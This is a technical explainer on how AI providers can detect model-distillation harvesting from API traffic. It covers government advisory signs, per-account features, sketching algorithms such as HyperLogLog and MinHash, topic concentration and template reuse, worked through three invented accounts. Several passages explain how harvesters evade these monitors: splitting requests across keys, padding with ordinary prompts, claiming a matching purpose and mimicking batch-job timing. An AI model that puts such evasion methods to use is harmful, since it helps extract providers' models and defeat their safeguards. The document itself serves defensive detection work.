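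Another sign is a new account that uses its maximum allowance immediately. Most companies start with a trial and grow, but a harvester replacing a banned account already has prompts waiting, as does an honest company that has just moved its whole product from another provider. The agencies also recommend watching for enterprise-scale throughput, which is more suspicious in an account supposedly held by one student than in one held by a bank.

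News reports on the advisory describe further signs. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists nonstop use around the clock and single accounts that log in from several network addresses and user agents (labels that identify the program making a request). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The table lists these signs and those that Anthropic and Google named, each with an example of an ordinary customer who might trigger it.

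| Sign in behaviour | Named by | Ordinary customer who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume on few subjects | Anthropic; SecureWorld on the advisory | A company that processes insurance claims |
| Highly repetitive structure | Anthropic | Any product with a long system prompt |
| Content useful for training a model | Anthropic | A publisher of exercises for programmers |
| Broad questions in chosen languages | Google | A general chatbot for speakers of those languages |
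| Identical patterns and timing across accounts | Anthropic | Companies whose scheduled jobs use the same public software |
| Quick move to a new model | Anthropic; SecureWorld on the advisory | A developer who always uses the latest model |
| Frequent switching between models | SecureWorld on the advisory | A product that sends easy questions to a cheaper model |
| Maximum use from the start | NSA, CISA and FBI | A company changing providers |
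| Heavy use for the subscription fee | NSA, CISA and FBI | A programmer who runs agents all day |
| Throughput of a large enterprise | NSA, CISA and FBI | A large enterprise |
| No idle periods | Paganini on the advisory | A product with users worldwide |
| Several addresses and programs on one account | Paganini on the advisory | A firm with several offices |

Paganini suggests that any one of the advisory's signs might mean nothing, but that the agencies expect the combination to be fairly reliable. Its reliability depends on whether the signs occur independently in honest traffic. Suppose 5% of honest accounts show each of four signs. About six honest accounts in a million would show all four if the signs were independent, but 5% would if the signs always occurred together. The signs can share a cause. A worldwide product that has just changed providers could, for that reason alone, reach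 its maximum on the first day, run all night, match a large enterprise's throughput and connect from many addresses. The true figure must lie between six in a million and 5%, and a provider would have to measure it on its own customers.

The advisory's details call for caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and run. The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' own claims. According to SecureWorld, it draws on industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts, and it repeats the report that MiniMax moved to a new model within 24 hours. (Paganini attributes that move to Moonshot, apparently by mistake.) Anthropic competes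 with the laboratories it accuses, and it used its February post to argue for US controls on chip exports.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations factually and legally groundless on 9 September and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reported. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The ministry's defence of distillation does little to resolve the dispute, because the agencies also call the technique legitimate and object to unauthorised access and use.

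### Evidence of who sent the requests

Anthropic used a different kind of evidence to identify the laboratories. It compared IP addresses, examined the infrastructure behind the accounts, and read request metadata, which is the information sent with a request other than its text. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with that company's public product plans.

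Such evidence can connect accounts and identify their owner, but it does not show what the owner did with the answers. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods, which suggests common control, but so would the accounts of a company that paid for several departments with one card. A researcher at an AI laboratory might also use Claude only to fix a bug. Behavioural signs such as a repeated template may suggest a purpose without identifying anyone.

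In these cases Anthropic could ban an account without establishing how its owner used the answers. It does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so knowing who was behind the account was enough. If a company in a permitted country opened one account under its own name, paid its bills and trained a rival model without disclosing it, its identity would not be grounds for a ban. The provider would have little evidence except the account's behaviour.

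## Building the record of one account

To compare accounts, a provider summarises each account's log entries as a row of features, which are numbers such as requests per day or the share of prompts that are new. These numbers depend on whose requests the provider combines, what period it covers, and how it adjusts for differences in volume.

Consider three invented accounts that each send 10,000 requests a week:

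- Account A is a web shop's support assistant. Shoppers write at any hour, though 80% of the requests arrive between 09:00 and 21:00. An answer takes five seconds on average.
- Account B generates mathematics training data. Its program sends 1,000 problems at 10:00 and another 1,000 at 16:00 every weekday, and stores the worked solutions. Over a week, 9,900 of the inputs are new and 100 are retries.
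- Account C is the regression test of a company that sells sales-analysis software. It sends the same 1,000 questions at 12:00 and 18:00 every weekday, so each question runs ten times a week.

B and C both keep eight requests running at a time. Their answers take 20 seconds on average, because both ask for full explanations.

### Whose requests to add together

The smallest practical unit is the API key. If a company gives each of its programs a separate key, each key's record describes one program. But customers can create more keys. If B's program alternated between ten keys, each would show only 1,000 requests a week.

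Keeping a record for each end user would separate the people who use a product like A. The provider usually sees only the product's key, so it depends on the customer to say which user sent each request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* mentions user profiles, in which customers supply details of their own users, but a harvester could invent as many users as it wanted. Researchers sometimes use network addresses instead, as Khilar did with public chat logs, but this merges people who share an office or university connection.

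A record per organisation combines all the keys on one bill but also mixes unrelated work. If B's 10,000 requests came from a company that also sent 190,000 ordinary ones, they would make up 5% of the total and barely change the company's averages.

Some accounts may even send requests on behalf of many outside users. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for customers. Most users sent few requests to a few models, but a small number sent many requests to a wide range of models. The researchers thought this smaller group might include proxies and routers.

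The provider can also merge the records of accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they share a payment card or take turns sending requests. This brings together the requests of a campaign split across accounts, but a mistaken link adds a stranger's requests to an innocent customer's record.

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, summarized each user session separately rather than the account's whole history, arguing that the whole history hides the moment when an attack begins. In Lee's simulated data, a harvesting session has about 33 requests, which may be enough to judge its pace but not to tell whether the account is working through a long list.

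It makes sense for a provider to store one record per key per hour or day and choose the unit of analysis later, because it can add small records together but cannot split a total. Medians cannot be added the way counts and sums can, so a provider that wants the typical prompt length for a week should store how many prompts fell into each range of lengths.

### Over what period

A fixed window, such as a calendar week, is the simplest to compute, but it can split a burst between two records. The data-analyst job described earlier sends 20,000 requests in 14 hours. If it started at 17:00 on a Sunday and the provider's week ended at midnight, each week's record would contain 10,000 requests from the job.

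A sliding window always covers the last seven days. The provider keeps a summary for each day, and every night it adds the newest summary and drops the oldest.

Alternatively, the provider can give older requests less weight. With a half-life of *h* days, a request that is *d* days old has a weight of 2^(−*d*/*h*). If *h* is 7, a request counts fully today, half as much in a week, and one-sixteenth as much in four weeks. The provider needs to store only one running total for each count, which it shrinks a little each day and increases with each new request. However, if a customer disputes a flag, the provider can't point to a definite set of requests that produced the number.

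A long window captures more evidence but dilutes a change in behaviour. Lee's simulated harvesters send ordinary requests for about ten days on average before they start probing, and their main collection phase typically lasts about a month. A 90-day window would mix the ordinary requests with the harvesting, whereas a one-week window would soon contain only harvesting. These durations are Lee's assumptions, and real campaigns may move faster.

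The benign reference, the sample of ordinary traffic used for comparison, needs a time window too. Khilar compared each week with the previous four so that slow changes in what people ask would not look suspicious. On Chutes, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 within a year, so a definition of "unusually long answers" set in spring 2025 would have been out of date a year later.

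Short windows also leave fewer requests to judge by. If a share *p* of an account's requests has some property, the share observed among *n* requests typically misses it by

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten requests and half a point with 10,000. Khilar's monitor therefore excluded accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week. Khilar's separate study of request timing required at least ten requests in an hour. The accounts in Moonshot's relay made about six requests a day, so they would meet the weekly minimum but not the hourly one.

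### Correcting for volume

Some features grow with the number of requests even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose a product's users ask about 1,000 subjects equally often. Its first 100 requests will cover about 95 of them, and 10,000 requests will cover practically all. A raw count of subjects would make a small account look narrower than a large one whose users behave the same way.

Entropy, a measure of spread, has the same problem. It is

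*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of requests in category *i*. *H* is 0 when everything falls into one category and 9.97 when 1,000 categories are equally common. Raising 2 to the power *H* converts it into an effective number of categories. But 100 requests can never give an *H* above log₂ 100, or 6.64, however varied the users are.

A common correction adds (*K* − 1) / (2*n* ln 2), where *K* is the number of categories seen so far. With 10,000 requests, it raises the estimate in this example from 9.89 to the true 9.97. With 100 requests, it raises the estimate only from about 6.5 to 7.2, because it cannot make up for hundreds of subjects that have not yet appeared.

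Comparing accounts at equal size is more reliable. The provider can draw the same number of requests at random from each account, or calculate the expected result directly. If input *i* occurs *N*ᵢ times among *N* requests, a draw of *m* requests contains on average

Σ [1 − C(*N* − *N*ᵢ, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)]

different inputs, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For B and C this gives:

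| Requests drawn | Different inputs in B | Different inputs in C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 999 | About 650 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |

A draw of 100 hides almost all of C's repetition. The provider should therefore use the largest draw the accounts allow, since a smaller one can discard needed evidence.

Khilar's query monitor corrects for volume in another way. It adds up numbers that describe an account's *n* queries, subtracts what *n* ordinary queries would contribute, and divides by √*n*, because chance variation in a total grows with √*n*. For a single subject, a simple version is

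*z* = (*k* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)),

where *k* is the number of the account's requests on that subject and *p* is the subject's share of ordinary traffic. Suppose mathematics makes up 4% of ordinary traffic and 8% of an account's requests. The score is about 2 if the account sent 100 requests and 20 if it sent 10,000.

Accounts whose requests resemble independent draws from the ordinary mix now get similar scores whatever their size. For any other account, *z* rises with both its volume and how unusual it is, so a large customer with slightly unusual habits can outrank a small harvester. Storing the plain share, 8%, beside *z* guards against this.

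### Summaries that save memory

An exact count of an account's different inputs requires a list of all of them. HyperLogLog, a standard algorithm, estimates the number from about 1.5 kilobytes of memory:

1. Run each input through a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking string of 0s and 1s. The same input always gives the same string.
2. Count the 0s at the start of the string. About half of all strings start with at least one 0, a quarter with at least two, and one in 1,024 with at least ten.
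3. Keep only the longest run of 0s so far. A run of ten suggests roughly 1,000 different inputs. Repeated inputs make no difference, because they give the same strings again.

A single string with an unusually long run could by chance distort the estimate, so the algorithm sorts the strings into, say, 2,048 groups, keeps the length of the longest run in each, and combines those lengths. The typical error is then 1.04/√2,048, or 2.3%, so the estimate for C would usually fall between 977 and 1,023.

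These summaries can also be merged correctly by taking the longer run of 0s in each group. If C sent its midday runs through one key and its evening runs through another, merging the two summaries would give the right count of about 1,000 different inputs, while adding the two counts would give 2,000.

HyperLogLog treats two inputs that differ by one character as entirely different. MinHash instead estimates how much two texts overlap. For example, "Where is my order 4417" and "Where is my order 5203" each contain four pairs of neighbouring words. They share three of the five distinct pairs, so their overlap is 3/5.

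MinHash uses a hash function to turn every pair into a number and keeps each text's smallest number. The two texts have the same smallest number only if it comes from one of the three shared pairs, which happens with probability 3/5. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the overlap, here with a typical error of about 0.04.

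Comparing every pair among 10,000 signatures would still take about 50 million comparisons. To avoid most of them, the provider can divide each signature into 16 bands of eight numbers and compare two texts only if they agree on a whole band. For texts with an overlap of *J*, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁶,

which is 95% at an overlap of 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.3.

### Volume and timing features

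The number of different inputs separates B from C, but it depends on the text. Volume and timing features do not. For the three accounts they come out as follows:

| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per week | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests on a weekday | About 1,430 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests in the busiest hour | About 95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Effective number of hours used per day | 20 | 2 | 2 |
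| Average requests in flight when busy | 0.13 | 8 | 8 |
| CV of gaps while busy | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| CV of gaps over the whole week | About 1.5 | About 45 | About 45 |

None of these volumes would stand out. In three one-hour samples of the Chutes data, Khilar found that the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of all requests, and one account sent 410,049 requests in an hour.

The effective number of hours is 2 to the power of the entropy of an account's hour-of-day profile. It clearly separates A from B, but any legitimate scheduled job will also look like B. Nixon and colleagues found that traffic on Chutes peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC). They also found that some heavy users were active at regular intervals, and attributed this to daily routines or scheduled jobs.

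How steady an account's traffic looks depends on the time window used to measure it. The coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests is close to 1 for all three accounts while they are busy, assuming that answer times vary widely. Over the whole week, the long pauses between runs raise it to about 45 for B and C. If a provider calls one account "steady" and another "bursty", the difference might come only from its choice of window.

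Lee lists the spread of the gaps as the key signal of harvesting. For a simulation, Lee set the standard deviation by hand at about 8 seconds for a harvester and 45 for a heavy but honest user. The average gaps also differ, at 3 and 12 seconds, so the coefficients of variation are much closer, at about 2.7 and 3.8. Lee's honest user sends only a quarter of their traffic through the API, so the comparison is mostly between a program and a person, whereas C is also a program.

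The average number of requests in flight (started but not finished) equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time an answer takes. During a run, B sends 0.4 requests a second and waits 20 seconds for each answer, so it averages eight requests in flight. If workers pause between requests, the provider can add the pause to the answer time to estimate the number of workers. In live tests with workers that were always busy, Khilar's estimates were mostly within half a worker of the true number. A fixed number of workers is a sign of a program with a queue, and C has one too.

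Khilar also tried an active test, delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by 0.15 seconds. On keys with a single worker, the next request started later after a delayed answer. This strongly suggested automation, but legitimate batch jobs reacted the same way.

Another feature is the share of requests sent through a batch endpoint, a separate service for customers who can wait for their answers. B and C can both wait, so both might use it. A company that sorts stored reviews into positive and negative might use it too. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) gives sentiment analysis of text in a database as an example of work that arrives in large batches.

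To measure ramp-up, a provider can divide an account's volume on its first full day by its volume on its busiest day. The ratio is 1 for both B, which already has problems to send, and C, whose test questions existed before the account did. The ratio would probably be lower for a new shop assistant, unless the shop switched it on for every customer at once. It would also be lower for a patient harvester like those in Lee's simulation.

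Usage against subscription price, one of the federal advisory's indicators, does not apply to these three accounts because they pay by the token.

How quickly an account switches to a new model is no better at separating B from C. B has good reason to switch on release day, as MiniMax did, and so does C, because a company runs its regression test on a new model to decide whether to adopt it. A would switch later, after the shop had tested the new model. In the Chutes data, Khilar found 16 accounts that each sent exactly 273 requests in an hour, all at the same moments, with each account using a different model. This looks like somebody comparing models, though nobody outside knows who.

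B and C match on all these measures because the schedule and the number of workers are script settings, and the two programs' purposes don't require different ones. In practice, two such accounts would rarely match this closely, but the differences would come from how their engineers had set them up, so a rule based on them would fail on the next pair. Khilar proves that if a campaign gives each worker its own key, its request times can have the same distribution as those of honest batch jobs. Any timing test that wrongly flags at most 1% of such jobs then catches at most 1% of such campaigns.

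### When the provider cannot keep the text

Volume and timing features need only times, account names, models and token counts. The public Chutes data contain these fields but no prompts. Nixon and colleagues inferred which requests belonged to the same conversation by looking for prompts long enough to contain an earlier prompt and answer from the same user. The data also record how many prompt tokens the servers had saved from earlier requests, which indicates that requests began with the same text.

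Some contracts leave the provider with little more than this. Under Anthropic's older form of zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or answers after it has returned the answer. It grants this to each organisation separately, and a customer can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, so the text may be available for only part of a company.

There are several exceptions. Anthropic normally requires 30 days' retention for its Covered Models, which include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their 5.1 and 5.2 successors. It keeps batch jobs for 29 days, even for customers with zero retention. It also keeps its safety classifiers' results for those customers, and it may keep flagged text for up to two years. It keeps the classifiers' scores for flagged chats for up to seven years.

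Privacy law does not always require deletion either. Anthropic's arrangement for data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets the company keep some data with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

A provider that deletes text after 30 days may not keep it long enough to learn from confirmed cases. Lee assumes that investigators identify only 10% of harvesting sessions, after a median delay of 90 days. On that assumption, only about 1.4% of the confirmations would come within 30 days. For the rest, the provider would have only the features it had calculated before deleting the text, and could not test a new feature on them.

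OpenAI excludes customers' content from its abuse-monitoring logs under zero data retention and a related option, Modified Abuse Monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction individually, so they cannot detect a pattern that appears only across requests. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the new system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

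A provider could also update its summaries as each request passes through and then discard the text. Anthropic already does something similar in a diagnostic tool for customers with zero retention, which briefly keeps hashes and token-count estimates to compare one request with the next. But that tool helps customers reuse earlier prompts more efficiently, and a contract may not allow the same processing for monitoring. Nobody could read a prompt from a HyperLogLog summary, but MinHash signatures would be more sensitive, because anyone who held one could check whether an account had sent a known text.

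Anthropic announced a different compromise on 1 September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting sophisticated misuse requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. Eligible customers can now keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. The systems look for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, and report directly to the customer. That works well for a bank with a leaked key, but it would do little against a customer that was itself harvesting training data, because that customer would receive the warning.

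## Topic concentration

Volume and timing could not tell account B, which generates mathematics training data, from account C, which runs a regression test. A provider that keeps the text can also look at what the requests are about. Anthropic put huge volume in a few areas first among its hallmarks of harvesting, and topic concentration turns that description into a number. Providers' own detection methods are not public, as Khilar notes, but a standard calculation has four steps:

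1. Convert the text of each request into an embedding.
2. Assign the embedding to a topic cell, a region of the embedding space that holds texts on similar subjects.
3. Divide the number of requests in each cell by the account's total to get the account's shares.
4. Reduce the shares to one or more summary numbers.

A common way to make the cells is k-means clustering. The provider chooses a number of cells, say 100, and places that many centres among the embeddings of its benign reference. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. It then assigns each new request to the cell with the nearest centre.

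Alternatively, a model can sort requests into categories that people defined in advance. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used 60 categories of work for messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Named categories are easier to explain to a customer who disputes a flag, but someone has to think of them first. A provider can also compare all the embeddings in a window directly with those of ordinary traffic, without sorting requests into groups. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) used this method.

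### Summarising the shares

Shannon entropy, used earlier as a measure of spread, can also measure how widely an account's requests are spread across topics. It is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the account's requests in cell *i*. The effective number of topics is exp(*H*).

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is

*HHI* = Σ *p*ᵢ².

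*HHI* equals the probability that two requests picked at random, with replacement, come from the same cell. Its inverse, 1/*HHI*, is another kind of effective number.

Neither measure depends on which subjects the account asks about. For that, the provider can calculate the divergence from its overall topic mix,

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the share of cell *i* in the benign reference. *D* is 0 if the account has the same mix as everyone else, and grows as it concentrates on subjects that others rarely raise.

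Suppose 60% of the requests to account A, the shop's support assistant, are about tracking orders, 20% about returns, 10% about products and 10% about payments. B sends 95% mathematics and 5% physics. C sends 95% sales analysis and 5% spreadsheet formulas. In the provider's overall mix, A's four subjects have shares of 5%, 2%, 2% and 1%, B's two have 4% and 1%, and C's two have 2% and 1%. The results are:

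| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy *H* | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of topics, exp(*H*) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1/*HHI* | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Divergence *D* | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

All the measures separate A from B, but the first four are identical for B and C. The divergence differs in the wrong direction, with the innocent C scoring higher than B because sales analysis is rarer than mathematics in this invented mix.

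Entropy gives more weight to small topics than the Herfindahl index does. If A's payment questions were split across ten cells with 1% each, its effective number would rise from 3.0 to 3.7, while 1/*HHI* would rise only from 2.4 to at most 2.5. The Herfindahl index is therefore better for measuring whether one subject dominates, and entropy is better for measuring how long the tail is.

The Herfindahl index is also easier to correct for volume. If *N*ᵢ of an account's *N* requests fall into cell *i*, then

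Σ *N*ᵢ(*N*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

gives the right answer on average for a small account as well as a large one. Divergence has the opposite problem to entropy, since chance makes it too high. With 100 cells, an account that sends 1,000 requests drawn from the ordinary mix will typically score about 0.05 instead of 0. A cell that is empty in the reference would make *D* infinite, so the provider has to add a small amount to every *q*ᵢ.

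### Cells, embeddings and system prompts

B looks narrow only because the provider has put all of mathematics into one cell. Suppose it uses smaller cells, and B's mathematics problems spread evenly over 50 of them. C's sales questions spread over 20, and each of A's four subjects over five. The effective numbers become:

| Cells | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Small | 15 | 50 | 21 |

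B has moved from joint narrowest to broadest, although its requests are the same. A provider that calculates the measure at both sizes can see that B is narrow overall but varied within its subject. Many training sets fit this pattern, but so does the traffic from a good mathematics tutor.

K-means places more centres where ordinary traffic is dense, so its cells are uneven in size. In the chat logs that Khilar studied, about 1.5% of ordinary requests fell into the region of mathematics problems useful for training. Of 100 cells, perhaps one or two would cover that region, while a popular subject like programming might get dozens. A programming product would then look broad and a mathematics dataset would look narrow, partly because of how the provider built its cells.

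Small cells also separate texts on the same subject. Khilar measured the distance between rephrased versions of the same mathematics problem and found a median of 0.67. Only 35% lay within 0.5 of each other, the width the study used to look for near-copies. With cells of about that width, a job that rephrases each problem several times could appear to cover more subjects than it does.

Detection accuracy also depends on the embedding model. One of Khilar's simpler detectors counted the requests in each topic cell and looked for unusual increases. With one embedding model, it caught 37% of mathematics campaigns that had been half filled with ordinary requests, at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. With a second model, developed from the first, it caught 9% at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Results might differ more between less closely related models. Switching to the second model improved another of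 Khilar's detectors, so a provider can't assume that one model will be best for every detector.

The provider also has to decide which part of a request to embed. A system prompt may be several hundred words long, while the user's question has ten. As a rough approximation, suppose the embedding of the whole request is 90% system prompt and 10% question. Two questions with a similarity of 0 would then produce requests with a similarity of 0.99 (if neither resembles the system prompt). A general chatbot that answers questions about cooking, tax and football would appear to have a single topic. Many small embedding models also process only the first few hundred tokens, so the question might not affect the embedding at all.

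Embedding only the input avoids this, but a message like "make it shorter" has no clear topic without the earlier conversation. Some customers put their fixed instructions and the changing content into one message, and the provider must separate them before it can measure the topic. For agents, the provider should count each task once. Otherwise, one 40-step program repair will weigh as much as 40 questions.

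### Which mix is ordinary?

An account's divergence depends on the overall topic mix it is compared with, which varies between providers and models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that labelled requests to DeepSeek's models were mostly about translating knowledge and developing technology, while those to MiniMax's models were mostly creative writing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter, found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens. The studies divided up the traffic differently and used different samples, but by either one's results, a fiction-writing app would look normal on some models and unusual on others. *State of AI* also found that the mix shifted from week to week, which is another reason to keep the reference mix recent.

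Topic concentration can miss an account that collects training data on a popular subject. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 44% of sampled API traffic involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations. If the provider treated those tasks as one cell, an account that sent nothing else would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.44), or about 0.8. A contract-review product would score 4.6 if legal work made up 1% of traffic. By this measure, MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude's coding ability would have looked much more ordinary than the contract-review product.

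### How narrow are real business accounts?

To choose a threshold, a provider needs to know how concentrated its honest customers' topics are. No provider appears to have published how topic concentration varies across API accounts. The available figures describe either pooled traffic or people using chat services.

In the pooled API traffic in the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, the 15 largest groups of uses made up about half the total. Debugging web applications and resolving technical problems had about 6% each, marketing materials 4.7%, and business and recruitment data 1.9%. This looks fairly broad, but pooled figures say little about individual accounts. If each account counts in proportion to its requests, then

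entropy of the pooled mix = average entropy of the accounts + average divergence of the accounts from that mix.

The pooled effective number would be 100 for a hundred equally large products that each handle a different subject, and also for a hundred chatbots that each cover all 100 subjects evenly. The formula also implies that if honest accounts are much narrower than the pool, they must on average diverge strongly from it, so high divergence cannot be rare among them.

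Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that used ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. In a given week, more than half of active users worked on documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many also used it for research, planning, legal questions or data analysis. Staff thus used the chatbot for many kinds of work, and the most common kinds were similar across industries. But the study excluded the API, where a product built by one of these companies might do a single task, such as reading invoices.

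Individuals also vary widely in how many topics they ask about. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. One user's questions fell into only four main topics, largely about history and government, while another's fell into more than 20. A threshold that treated four topics as suspicious would therefore flag someone who is mainly interested in history.

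### Narrow customers and broad harvesters

Single-purpose products cause false alarms here, as they did with average similarity. An invoice firm's requests may all fall in one cell, however small the provider makes it. A test suite can be equally narrow, as C shows, and an account that a student uses only for chemistry homework would be too.

Harvesters may also cover many topics. Alpaca's procedure filtered out near-copies, and the job built on GPT-4's map of human knowledge would have an effective number of 126 if each of its disciplines had its own cell and an equal share. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's campaign sought reasoning "across diverse tasks", an exception to Anthropic's first hallmark.

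In tests by Khilar, the range of subjects strongly affected a detector that looked for groups of accounts with unusual shared interests. The detector caught simulated campaigns that used *MetaMath*'s mathematics problems in 93% of weeks, but caught those that used Alpaca's prompts in 1%, no more often than campaigns made of random real users' prompts. Harmless evaluations showed the same pattern. Groups of accounts that ran a set of school mathematics problems triggered the detector in about 80% of weeks, but those that ran MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, triggered it in only 2% to 7%.

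Khilar also tried a plain topic-concentration statistic and a classifier that distinguished dataset prompts from chat, both on the group of accounts that the detector had selected. Their AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harvesting case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 0.5. But at thresholds that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, neither method caught any campaigns.

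Those results are compatible because the AUC covers the whole ranking, while a 1% threshold depends on the few highest innocent scores. If every harvester scored above 84 of 100 innocent cases and below the other 16, the AUC would be 0.84, but any threshold low enough to catch a harvester would also flag those 16 innocent cases. Khilar found that the most dataset-like accounts in every week were innocent.

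The experiment used consumer chat and tested groups rather than single customers, so it doesn't prove that every measure of concentration would fail on a commercial API. But API customers include many products built to do one job, so there is little reason to expect fewer innocent accounts with a narrow range of topics on an API than in consumer chat.

Distance from ordinary traffic had a similar weakness. As Khilar mixed more real users' prompts into a campaign, the main detector's success rate fell to one-half when the campaign was about 0.035 from the reference. The most distinctive groups of innocent accounts had a median distance of 0.145, about four times as far.

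This kind of mixing, called padding, also reduces an account's divergence. If useful subjects make up a share *p* of ordinary traffic and a harvester devotes a share *c* of its requests to them, the lowest divergence it can achieve is

*c* ln(*c*/*p*) + (1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 1.48%, as in Khilar's data, a harvester that asks only about the useful subjects has a divergence of at least 4.2. If it makes half its requests ordinary ones, the minimum falls to 1.4, but it must send twice as many requests to collect the same amount of useful material.

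### Comparing an account with its stated purpose and its past

Topic concentration is more useful when the provider has reason to expect a particular mix of topics. If a customer says its account runs a shop assistant, the provider can replace the overall mix in the formula for *D* with that of known shop assistants. A would score close to 0. If mathematics and physics each made up 0.1% of shop assistants' traffic, B would score 6.7, and the provider could ask why a shop needs 9,500 mathematics problems a week.

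B could avoid the question by calling itself a mathematics tutor. The comparison is therefore most likely to catch a careless harvester, a stolen key, or an employee using the company's account for another project. It also helps clear innocent customers, since C's narrow traffic is what a company selling sales-analysis software would send. But a narrow subject that fits the description doesn't confirm that the description is true.

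The provider can also compare an account with its own past. Suppose someone at A's company starts a job that adds 10,000 mathematics requests a week to the account's usual 10,000. The effective number of topics rises only from 3.0 to 3.4, which indicates slightly less concentration. But if mathematics previously made up 0.1% of the account's traffic, the divergence of the new week from the old mix is about 2.8. An investigator can also use the subject and start date to decide which requests to examine first.

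A company that adds homework help to its app could produce the same jump. An account would show no jump if it had harvested since its first day, or if it changed its mix of topics slowly while the provider kept updating the baseline. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen baseline beside the updated one. For a single account, that would reveal a gradual move from shop questions to mathematics, but it would also flag more customers whose products had changed for ordinary reasons.

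## Template reuse

B's mathematics dataset and C's regression test scored the same on topic concentration. A provider that keeps the text of requests can also compare their wording. Programs usually build requests from templates, but the provider receives only the finished prompts, so it first has to work out which words belong to the template and which fill its slots.

### Shared openings and near-copies

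Prompt caching already detects some template reuse, because it identifies requests that start with the same tokens. A model processes a prompt from the first token to the last, and the server can save the intermediate results. If another request has the same opening, the server saves computing time by reusing those results up to the first difference. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, measured this reuse on Alibaba's cloud service without seeing any prompts, because the service had replaced each group of four tokens with a hash.

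A high rate of cache reuse can come from a conversation rather than a template, because each turn repeats the earlier turns. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests on Chutes reused either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, a pattern they would expect from conversations.

Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage View of KV Cache*, separated the two sources of reuse by comparing RAGBench, a collection of questions about supplied documents, with WildChat, the public log of chatbot conversations that Khilar used. The possible reuse was similar, at 71% in RAGBench and 74% in WildChat, but in RAGBench it came mostly from text shared between sessions, while in WildChat it came mostly from earlier turns of the same conversation. A provider looking for templates should therefore count the separate conversations that share an opening, rather than the requests that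 do.

Caching also misses any shared text after a template's first slot. The data-analyst template described earlier begins "You are an expert data analyst working in {industry}", so prompts for different industries share only eight words at the start. Many servers store results in blocks of about 16 tokens and would record no reuse, because the shared opening is too short to fill a block.

MinHash can find shared wording anywhere in a prompt. It compares short runs of neighbouring words, called shingles, such as the word pairs in the earlier example. If the fixed text contributes *F* shingles and each prompt adds *V* of its own, two prompts from the same template have an overlap of

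*F* / (*F* + 2*V*).

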